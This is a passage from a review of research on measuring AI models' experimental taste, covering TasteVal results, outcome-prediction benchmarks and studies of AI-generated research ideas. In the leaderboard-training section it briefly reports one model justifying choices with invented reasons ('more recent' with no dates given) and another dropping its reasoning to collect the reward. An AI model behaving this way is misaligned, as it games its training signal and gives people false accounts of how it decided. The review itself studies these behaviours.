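| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 | 37.2 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. A different set of eight could raise or lower all the scores together, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score.

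The compute multiplier began growing much faster at the end of 2025. Before then, it doubled about every 14 months (interval 6.6 to 54). From the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it doubled about every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with many changes, including dropping the two newest models and comparing every model directly with the experts, and the typical estimate of the later doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The date of the change is less certain, as it fell on GPT-5.2's release in only 48 percent of their resampled datasets.

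Final scores grew much more slowly. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant acceleration.

### Why one trend accelerated and the other did not

The two trends are compatible because research usually gets harder as it goes on. An expert may make most of the possible improvement in the first few hours and spend the rest of the time on small gains. Near the end, a slightly better score takes an expert many hours of work.

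Suppose an expert scores 0.25 after 5 hours and gains another 0.25 each time the hours double, reaching 1 after 40 hours. Three successive models finish their 40 hours with scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The expert needed 5, 10 and 40 hours to reach those scores, so the models' compute multipliers are 0.125, 0.25 and 1. The final score doubles from each model to the next, while the multiplier doubles and then quadruples.

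The published results show the same pattern. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the compute multiplier rose sevenfold and the performance multiplier rose from 0.37 to 1.01. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by another factor of 2.7, but the performance multiplier rose by only 13 percent.

A steady rise in final scores can therefore make the compute multiplier accelerate, even if nothing unusual happened to the models in December 2025. The saving in processor time is still real, and the three-month doubling would matter to a laboratory short of processors because it could get the same results with fewer experiments. The slower trend in final scores measures how much the finished work has improved. That trend might have sped up by too little for TasteVal to detect. The most likely date for a change in it was also 11 December 2025, but a change that size could easily have arisen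 by chance.

### What happens when the set-up changes

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could hide some of a model's skill, since a researcher who writes the code may notice things that a report leaves out. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the usual set-up, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone, the model did about three times as many training runs and was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score.

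This suggests that dividing the work doesn't hurt Opus 4.8's performance, and that coding ability no longer limits a model of this level on these tasks. The fixed Coder probably matters more for older models, such as GPT-4, which would have struggled to run the experiments at all. But Jaffe and Sherburn tried the combined set-up with only one model, the one they already used as the Coder.

Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with its reasoning setting, from 0.58 at the lowest to 0.97 at the medium and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made a version that could not pause between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On the six tasks used for this comparison, its multiplier was 1.38 times that of ordinary Opus 5.0 at the highest setting, and it cost 53 percent more. The interval for that ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have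 been no gain.

With extra thinking, the model read more of the literature, often wrote down a numerical prediction before a result came in, and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Supervisors try to teach students these habits. These changes also show that a compute multiplier applies to a model at a particular setting, and that some of the saving in experiments requires more thinking.

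Ordinary research often has no visible score, so the most important check removed it. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher knew a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and could not see the validation set. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison with experts also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the score and might have done worse without it too.

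Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. In the data-selection task, this would be like judging a filter on raw web pages when the real test uses clean articles. Choosing a good measure is part of research judgment, and the ordinary version of TasteVal makes that choice for the Researcher.

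### What kinds of experiments the models proposed

A high multiplier could come from original ideas or from using known ones well. To find out which, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions by 18 models into four classes. A Tuned submission follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings. A Composed one combines several published methods in a new way. A Modified one changes the structure of a published method, and an Invented one contains a part that does not exist in the literature.

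In the data-selection task, using a standard quality filter with a stricter cut-off would count as Tuned. Combining that filter with a published rule for repeating text in small languages would count as Composed. Redesigning the filter to use different criteria for each language might count as Modified.

None of the 540 submissions was classified as Invented, and neither were any of the about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most successful runs. Better runs contained more ambitious work. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, while most from runs above 0.5 were Composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol.

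The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their final submissions, 20 percent were Tuned, 72 percent Composed and 8 percent Modified. The result doesn't show that people are more original than models. It may only mean that combining known methods well works better than inventing a new one when the problem is small and well defined and the limit is 40 processor hours. A language model assigned the labels, and it could have missed an earlier paper or misjudged how much a method had changed.

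Models and people still differed most clearly in how they interpreted results. The best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. Two older models had the same weakness more severely in METR's speedrun study. The experts usually changed one thing per experiment, whereas Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together and rarely abandoned an idea midway.

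Newer models keep making progress for longer. After the thirtieth hour, 43 percent of Fable 5.1's runs improved their test score, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 mostly took their first working solution and adjusted its settings.

### Is experimental taste separate from general capability?

TasteVal scores closely follow general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining results from many benchmarks. They fitted one line to the models before GPT-5.2 and another to the models from GPT-5.2 onward. The two lines explain 95 percent of the variation in the compute multiplier, measured on a logarithmic scale. Because ECI predicts the multiplier this well, TasteVal may be measuring general capability rather than a separate skill.

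But both numbers rise over time, so they could be correlated without measuring the same thing. A model's release date predicts its multiplier just as well as its ECI score does, with a similar pair of lines accounting for 96 percent of the variation. A better test would compare many models with the same ECI score to see whether their multipliers differ. TasteVal has too few models, and too much uncertainty about each, to do this well.

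The multiplier also began to rise faster with ECI. Before GPT-5.2, it doubled with every 15.7 points, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. A 10-point gain used to multiply it by about 1.6 and now multiplies it by about 4.5. Anyone who relied on the earlier models to estimate TasteVal results from ECI would have badly underestimated the later ones.

Experimental taste is worth measuring even if it has so far been a by-product of general capability. If labs began to train models specifically to design experiments, taste could improve independently of general capability, and the ECI might not reflect the change.

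### Does TasteVal measure research taste?

The AI researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have objected that TasteVal measures metric optimisation, a much narrower skill than research taste. The objection has considerable merit, because every task has a number to improve, and Jaffe and Sherburn themselves attribute the progress so far to shallow and moderate optimisation.

Optimising a metric with few experiments takes judgment. GPT-4 proposed more than three times as many experiments per run as Opus 5.5 and made almost no progress. Opus 4.8 gained nothing from doing three times as many training runs on its own. The compute multiplier also penalises brute force, because every wasted run uses up processor time. TasteVal therefore measures more than persistence, though "experimental taste" describes it better than "research taste".

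The tasks may also be unusually favourable to AI because they are new. On the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plotted spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the human experts for less money. In METR's speedrun study, where few easy gains remained, people overtook the older Opus 4.8 on larger budgets. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model would predict this difference even if Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.8 were equally good. Much of the work at a leading laboratory is probably more like the speedrun than like these new tasks.

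A related objection is that the tasks are too clean, since scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn reply that their tasks are messier than many others. On a 16-point scale of messiness devised at METR, they gave their own tasks an average of 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. They concede that their tasks lack some of the features that matter most in frontier research. Their hidden-score experiment is a better answer to the objection. It suggests that a messier task greatly lowers the multiplier but may not slow its growth, since the older and newer models lost similar proportions. The experiment covered only two models and four tasks, so the evidence for this is weak.

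A model can evidently do well at the kind of experiment design TasteVal tests and still fail at designing new AI evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests and added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design such evaluations. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). No program could score the designs, and the models had no number to improve.

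TasteVal also works at a smaller scale than leading laboratories. It uses one processor and runs one experiment at a time, while they run many large experiments at once. Researchers there have to choose a batch of experiments before seeing results, and judge whether a gain in a small model will hold in a large one. TasteVal tests neither skill. Jaffe and Sherburn think models are probably improving faster at using parallel experiments than sequential ones, though they have no measurements of this. If they are right, the three-month doubling time would understate the pace of improvement.

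The most serious omission is problem choice. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that if models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, TasteVal will overstate how fast research taste as a whole is improving. A political science study suggests that skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a research question and a method. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which.

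The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. For almost all the leading models released since January 2026, they preferred the model's design more than half the time. This jump came within weeks of the change in TasteVal's trend, even though the two studies used different fields and different kinds of ground truth, so TasteVal's result is less likely to come only from its choice of tasks or its formula. But the graders still mostly found the models' research questions less valuable than Snyder's. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were good, so Hall and Myers could not tell whether the models lacked judgment or had no clear standard to meet.

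## Can models predict how an experiment will turn out?

Outcome prediction is one of the easiest parts of research judgment to test separately from coding ability. The model writes no code, so weak programming cannot lower its score, and evaluators can check its prediction against the experiment's result.

Prediction also saves computing time and labour. An agent can propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them, so even a forecaster only somewhat better than chance helps a laboratory decide what to run first.

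### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test from published papers. They had a language model read papers from leading AI conferences and extract the methods compared, their scores, and a summary of each method without its results. Each question pairs two methods from the same paper, because different papers may test methods under different conditions. The right answer is the method that won on more of the paper's benchmarks. One question, for example, describes two methods of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to ignore its safety rules).

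Students experienced in reading AI papers checked the test questions against the originals in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11 to 2.5 percent. This left 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 for training. To limit contamination, every test pair included an idea published after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff.

GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 percent, even with a search tool that found and summarised earlier papers. Other leading models of the time, such as o3, did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes it hard to be sure. Each model saw every pair of ideas twice, in both orders, and got credit only if it chose the correct idea both times. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25 percent, while one that guessed once and repeated its answer would score 50. If GPT-4.1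 gave the same answer both times on, for example, 80 percent of the pairs, it would have been right on about 65 percent of those.

Training made a much bigger difference. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 earlier pairs, the combined system scored 77 percent. Training the model to write out its reasoning first gave only about 48 percent. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 45.0 to 53.7 percent with the same training data, so the gain seems to depend on what the model already knows or how well it reasons. The score also depended on what the search tool supplied. On 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0 percent with no search tool, 38.8 percent with abstracts of earlier papers and 53.0 percent with summaries of the full papers.

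Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, judged 45 difficult pairs in their own areas. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time. Using only the best researcher on each topic, selected afterwards, raised this to 60.0 percent, while the trained system scored 64.4 percent. The system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, 29 to 22, but the result does show that experts find this task hard, at least when they have about nine minutes per pair.

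The trained system might have learned shortcuts instead of anything about research. Wen and colleagues checked whether it favoured newer ideas or longer descriptions, and whether adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea would mislead it. The only bias they found was a slight one towards longer descriptions. They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as choosing the idea with more mathematics, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3 percent on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5 percent on pairs where it didn't. The system did worst when the more complex or specialised idea had lost, but was still right on more than 61 percent of those pairs.

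The most realistic test used 35 unpublished ideas from a human study of AI-written research ideas. Researchers had already spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Wen and colleagues paired every idea with the standard method it was meant to beat and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system correctly predicted which method did better in 21 of them (63.6 percent). With so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 78 percent, so this result alone cannot rule out guessing.

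### Training on leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. Each question names the benchmark, so a method can win on one benchmark and lose on another. They also allowed the two methods to come from different papers. This gives many more pairs, but one method may have won because its authors used a bigger model or tuned it more carefully. In another change, they did not separate training and test ideas by date.

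A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 77.1 percent on the 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. Both models had to answer correctly with each pair shown in both orders. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored no more than 25 percent. Outcome prediction therefore doesn't require a leading model, at least on familiar kinds of problem. The result also fits Wei's verifier's law, since past results provide a training signal that a program can check.

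Most of this advantage disappeared on 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. The trained versions of Qwen3 scored between 29 and 49 percent, and GPT-5 scored 46 percent. These pairs included near-ties, came from unfamiliar fields and used papers from 2024 onwards, which the models were less likely to have read. Any of these differences could have caused the drop, so it doesn't show how much contamination had raised the earlier scores.

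Mule and colleagues' best model scored 67.5 percent on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, well above the untrained GPT-4.1 but below Wen and colleagues' own trained system, which scored 77 percent.

Some of the trained models also favoured the newer idea when the two ideas were furthest apart in age. Mule and colleagues think this is partly reasonable, because newer methods often are better. One model justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Another version, rewarded for correct answers and for showing its reasoning, stopped reasoning and just gave an answer, so a model can evidently learn to predict winners without learning to give good reasons.

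### Predicting how much a score will change

A model can choose a winner without knowing whether the difference is large enough to matter. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict scores instead. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions for eight MLE-bench competitions. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score, the proposed change and the new code.

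This design avoids two weaknesses of published pairs. The outcomes were new, so no paper contained them. For half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for plausible changes that would make the score worse, so the set contained many failures. They excluded 19 changes because the runs failed or the predictions were unusable.

The main measure is R², the share of the variation in the predicted changes that a straight-line relationship with the actual changes accounts for. It is 1 when the predicted and actual changes lie exactly on a line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The slope of the line is how much the predicted change rises, on average, when the actual change rises by one unit.

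| Model | R² | Correct direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

The top three models rank in the same order as in TasteVal. Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea a forecaster ranks highest captures a fraction √R² of the best idea's advantage over an average one. For Opus 5.5 that fraction is about 70 percent, which would be useful to a lab with many ideas and little compute.

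Because all the slopes are below 1, Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, though any sensible forecaster will do this when it can't predict which ideas will turn out unusually well. It is more informative to look at how large the actual changes are when a model predicts large ones. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change, which is about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and about 0.6 for Kimi K3. Their predictions of large changes are therefore too large on average, though only slightly for Opus 5.5.

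Accuracy varied greatly between competitions. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 in the competition on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 in the one on identifying dog breeds. In the free-pizza competition, it almost exactly predicted a huge gain from adding the giver's username, which leaks the answer because normally only successful requests have a giver. Spotting such a leak is a skill, but a different one from predicting whether a new research idea will work.

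Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on which model wrote the code. They had both Fable 5.1 and the weaker Kimi K3 implement 66 other ideas from the same descriptions. For 58 of the ideas, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread of outcomes. This suggests that a small, precisely described change has a fairly definite outcome, which a model can predict without knowing who will implement it. The other eight were mostly vague ideas, which left choices to the implementer, or failed implementations.

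### TasteVal's prediction experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn used experiments from TasteVal to test prediction separately from experiment design. They selected 1,173 experiments, some proposed by people and others by models, from 120 runs on four tasks. The forecaster predicted each experiment's validation score after reading the task, the experiment's description, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run.

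The tasks use different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average size of the earlier changes in that run. Suppose the first three experiments in the data-selection project gave losses of 3.60, 3.52 and 3.50. The changes are 0.08 and 0.02, which average 0.05. If a model predicts 3.48 for the next experiment and the result is 3.46, its error is 0.02 and its scaled error is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very bad predictions could not dominate the average.

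As baselines, always predicting the run's most recent score gives an average scaled error of 0.608, and always predicting its best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different result. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this unavoidable error at 0.211. The true figure is probably higher, because they didn't measure the variation from the Coder implementing the same description differently.

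The average error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Models have closed half the gap between the most-recent-score rule and the noise floor, and on the current trend they would close 90 percent of it around October 2030. The compute multiplier, by contrast, has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Prediction error has fallen slowly while the compute multiplier has risen rapidly, partly because prediction error cannot fall below the noise floor and the multiplier has no comparable limit. Experiment design also doesn't require accurate score predictions, since a researcher can pick the more promising of two filters while being wrong about both losses. Still, the slow improvement in prediction is a reason not to attribute the multiplier's rapid rise mainly to better forecasting.

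### What the predictions rely on

In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on small problems they generated themselves. Each of the 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three ways of training a small neural network on it. Some questions vary the network's architecture (its structure, such as its width and number of layers), some vary the optimiser (the procedure that updates its weights), and the rest vary both. The model being tested has to choose which of the three will give the best final test result.

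Ren and colleagues ran every recipe ten times with different random seeds. They kept a question only if the winning recipe's worst run beat the best run of every competing recipe. This filter makes the answers reliable but removes the close decisions researchers often face.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 76.0, compared with 33.3 for guessing. Ten human researchers, who each answered 50 of the questions, averaged 51.0 percent, and the best scored 66.0. The leading models were right on 85 to 87 percent of the optimiser questions but at most 61 percent of the architecture questions. GPT-6 Astra had a higher compute multiplier than Opus 5 on TasteVal but scored lower here, with 66.2 percent overall and 38 percent on architecture. Being good at picking training recipes evidently doesn't always go with being good at running a whole series of experiments.

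Much of the success on ArchitectureIQ comes from a few regularities. For example, in short training runs, the recipe that moves the weights furthest without becoming unstable often performs best. A decision rule based on such regularities reached 78.2 percent, more than any language model, although Ren and colleagues developed it on the same collection of questions. Giving GPT-4o up to 20 written rules of thumb raised its score on a sample from 53.2 to 67.6 percent. The strongest model, Opus 5, gained little from the rules, probably because it had already learned most of them.

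The models' predictions depended little on the dataset. Ren and colleagues found 52 pairs of questions in which the three recipes stayed the same but changing the dataset changed which recipe won. The four models tested changed their answer in only 6 to 23 percent of the pairs and were right on 46 to 50 percent of the questions. A model that always gave the same answer to both questions in a pair could get up to 50 percent right. Such reversals were rare among the problems Ren and colleagues generated, so ignoring the dataset usually did little harm to the models' accuracy. It could be a serious weakness in a project like multilingual data selection, where the researcher changes little besides the data.

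### How much computing time prediction saves

Predictions are useful in practice if they help an agent get better results within the same budget. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested this with AIRA-dojo, an agent that repeatedly modifies its best solution so far. They had it write 15 possible next solutions at each step instead of one. A language model compared these in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Foster and colleagues chose ranking because they had found language models unreliable at forecasting scores.

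The agent worked on 20 machine learning tasks, with 24 hours on one graphics processor for each. Scores run from 0, the worst result any agent achieved, to 1, the best published result. The ordinary agent scored 0.684, and ranking the candidates raised this to 0.711. Letting the judge first run pilot experiments of up to five minutes raised the score to 0.729, even though the pilots used some of the available time. An impractical version that ran every candidate, without counting the extra time, scored 0.748. Ranking alone therefore achieved about 42 percent of that version's gain over the ordinary agent, and ranking with pilots achieved about 70 percent.

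Both versions took about 15 hours to reach the ordinary agent's final score. The improvement is only just statistically significant. In a random comparison on the same task, each version had about a 59 percent chance of beating the ordinary agent, and the lower ends of the 95 percent intervals were barely above 50 percent. The same 27-billion-parameter open model wrote and ranked the solutions, so the improvement did not come from using a stronger model to rank them.

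On 1,000 pairs of solutions from earlier runs, individual leading models chose the better one 65 to 67 percent of the time. Combining three of them gave 69 percent, while a five-minute pilot raised accuracy to 79 percent and a four-hour pilot to 84 percent. But the judge has to write and run code for a pilot, so the result again depends on coding ability, which prediction was meant to avoid. Foster and colleagues also defined the better solution as the one that eventually led to the higher score, and the earlier agents had spent more effort on solutions that looked good at the start.

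A researcher who can predict how a run will end can also save time by stopping it early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 20 percent of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions on a scale where repeating the last value earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 1. On smooth loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.62 of a curve-fitting method that used no information about the experiment beyond the curve. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison. Knowledge of how training works is more useful when the curve is hard to extrapolate.

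Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to decide which run to continue in groups of related pretraining runs. The chosen runs came close to the best final losses and took 34 to 43 percent less training than keeping the runs that were ahead at the time. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail, and those are the ones a laboratory would most like to stop.

### Experiments in the natural sciences

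A forecast can replace an experiment only if the researcher knows when to trust it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside AI research, with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the experiments came from studies published after March 31, 2025, to reduce the chance that models had seen the results in training. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or a written prediction.

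The models answered 14 to 26 percent of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the pairwise scores, because many of the questions have no short list of options to guess from. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the scores are about a year out of date. Background notes written by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but notes the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

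Sehwag and colleagues also asked experts and models how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5 percent of the time on results they considered unpredictable and about 80 percent of the time on those they considered highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20 percent however predictable they rated the result. A laboratory could therefore use an expert's ratings to decide which experiments it can safely skip, but it couldn't use the ratings of a model with the same overall accuracy this way. Pairwise accuracy doesn't capture this difference, but a Brier score would.

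### Does good prediction mean good judgment?

Authors usually publish an idea because it beat an alternative, so a model can do well on published pairs by recognising which description sounds like a paper's main proposal. Wen and colleagues found little sign that their system simply preferred newer ideas, but they could not rule out every shortcut. Ideas tried in a working laboratory also fail much more often than published ones. The small unpublished set and Bansal and colleagues' new experiments are therefore better evidence, even though their results are less impressive or their tasks smaller.

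Contamination also makes old test sets less useful each year. GPT-4.1 could not have learned the results of papers from late 2024 during its original training, but a model released in 2026 could have. New experiments avoid this problem but take computing time. Artificial datasets also avoid it, but they are less like real research.

Prediction differs from research judgment mainly in that the forecaster usually doesn't choose the options. It can correctly predict which of two experiments will do better without identifying that neither is worth running. Scoring forecasts on accuracy can even reward a preference for safe ideas. Suppose a filter has a 95 percent chance of lowering the loss by 0.001, and a new way of mixing languages has a 10 percent chance of lowering it by 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. A forecaster asked which will do better should choose the filter, and it will usually be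 right. But the average gain from the new mixture is 0.01, about ten times that of the filter, so a researcher who can tolerate some failures should try the mixture first.

Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that in practice, too, models that forecast about equally well can differ in how well they propose changes. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally good at predicting outcomes, with R² values of 0.41 and 0.38. When asked for changes that would improve a score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 62 percent. GPT-6 Astra may have proposed riskier changes, and a success rate does not measure how interesting an idea is. Still, a laboratory would not have expected such a large difference from the prediction scores alone.

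## Are AI-written research ideas as good as human ones?

The best-known test of whether models can come up with research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write their own ideas and to review a mixture of human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now more than two years old, so the scores are out of date. The study still matters because a follow-up found that its ratings poorly predicted how the ideas would turn out.

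### The blind comparison of 2024

Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 people doing both. All had published at a major AI conference, and most of the writers were doctoral students. The writers had ten days and spent an average of 5.5 hours. Each received $300, and the writers of the five best-rated ideas received another $1,000 each.

Si and colleagues required every idea to be a new way of prompting a language model. They wanted ideas that other people could later carry out, and prompting projects need little computing power.

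Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as bias, factuality or mathematics, and the model wrote an idea on the same topic, so that differences in topic would not skew the ratings. The writers and the model followed the same template, which ran from the problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and the lead author checked that this had not changed the content of the human ideas. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

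The AI ideas came from an agent that read related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, discarded near-duplicates and compared the rest in pairs to find the best. One set of 49 AI ideas contained the agent's own top choices. For another set, the lead author chose from the same pool by hand. Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10:

| Average rating | Human ideas | AI ideas chosen by the agent | AI ideas chosen by the researcher |
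|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on novelty, whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. They also scored higher on excitement, though this result was less secure for the ideas the agent chose itself. They scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The AI ideas chosen by the researcher scored higher on every measure than those chosen by the agent, and only 17 ideas were chosen by both. This suggests that the agent was worse at recognising good ideas than at producing them, though only one person made the human selection.

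The AI ideas were compared with fairly ordinary human ideas, not the writers' best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half ranked near the top and bottom, the halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The same measure gives 71.9 percent for papers about language models submitted to a leading 2024 conference, whose reviewers could see experimental results. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with those for feasibility (0.10).

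The agent also repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it wrote on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model to avoid them. The share of new ideas kept falling as the agent wrote more. Making many attempts is one of an agent's main advantages over a person, but it helps much less when most attempts repeat earlier ones.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

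The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), had 43 researchers carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea within them, without learning whether a human or an AI had written it. They had three months and spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They submitted their code and a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the projects blind. The unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' prediction test came from this study.

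| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI ones scored higher on all four measures, by a statistically significant margin. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but this lead is not significant when each project counts once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. However, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

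Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't explain the drop. Reviewers gave the two groups almost the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, and the researchers made about three changes per project in both groups. In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring to save time and money. For one of these ideas, the planned study with native speakers was a major reason for its high excitement score. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left out all six.

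The more important change was that reviewers could now see results. When they read a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". With the results, reviewers could see, for instance, that an elaborate method for making a model empathetic hardly beat a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with rival methods and high computing costs, which reviews of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

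The human ideas went through the same change in reviewing and lost much less, so the reviewers' optimism must have helped the AI ideas more. One likely reason is that the agent picked a few proposals out of thousands by how good they looked on paper, which favours ideas that read well whether or not they work. Part of the drop may also be luck. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, against about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. Scores that are high partly by chance tend to fall when measured again, but this could account for only about half a point of the 1.9-point drop.

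Ratings of untried ideas are therefore weak evidence of how good the ideas are. Even within each group, ratings from before and after the ideas were tried were only weakly related in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A benchmark based only on ratings of untried ideas may reward persuasive proposals.

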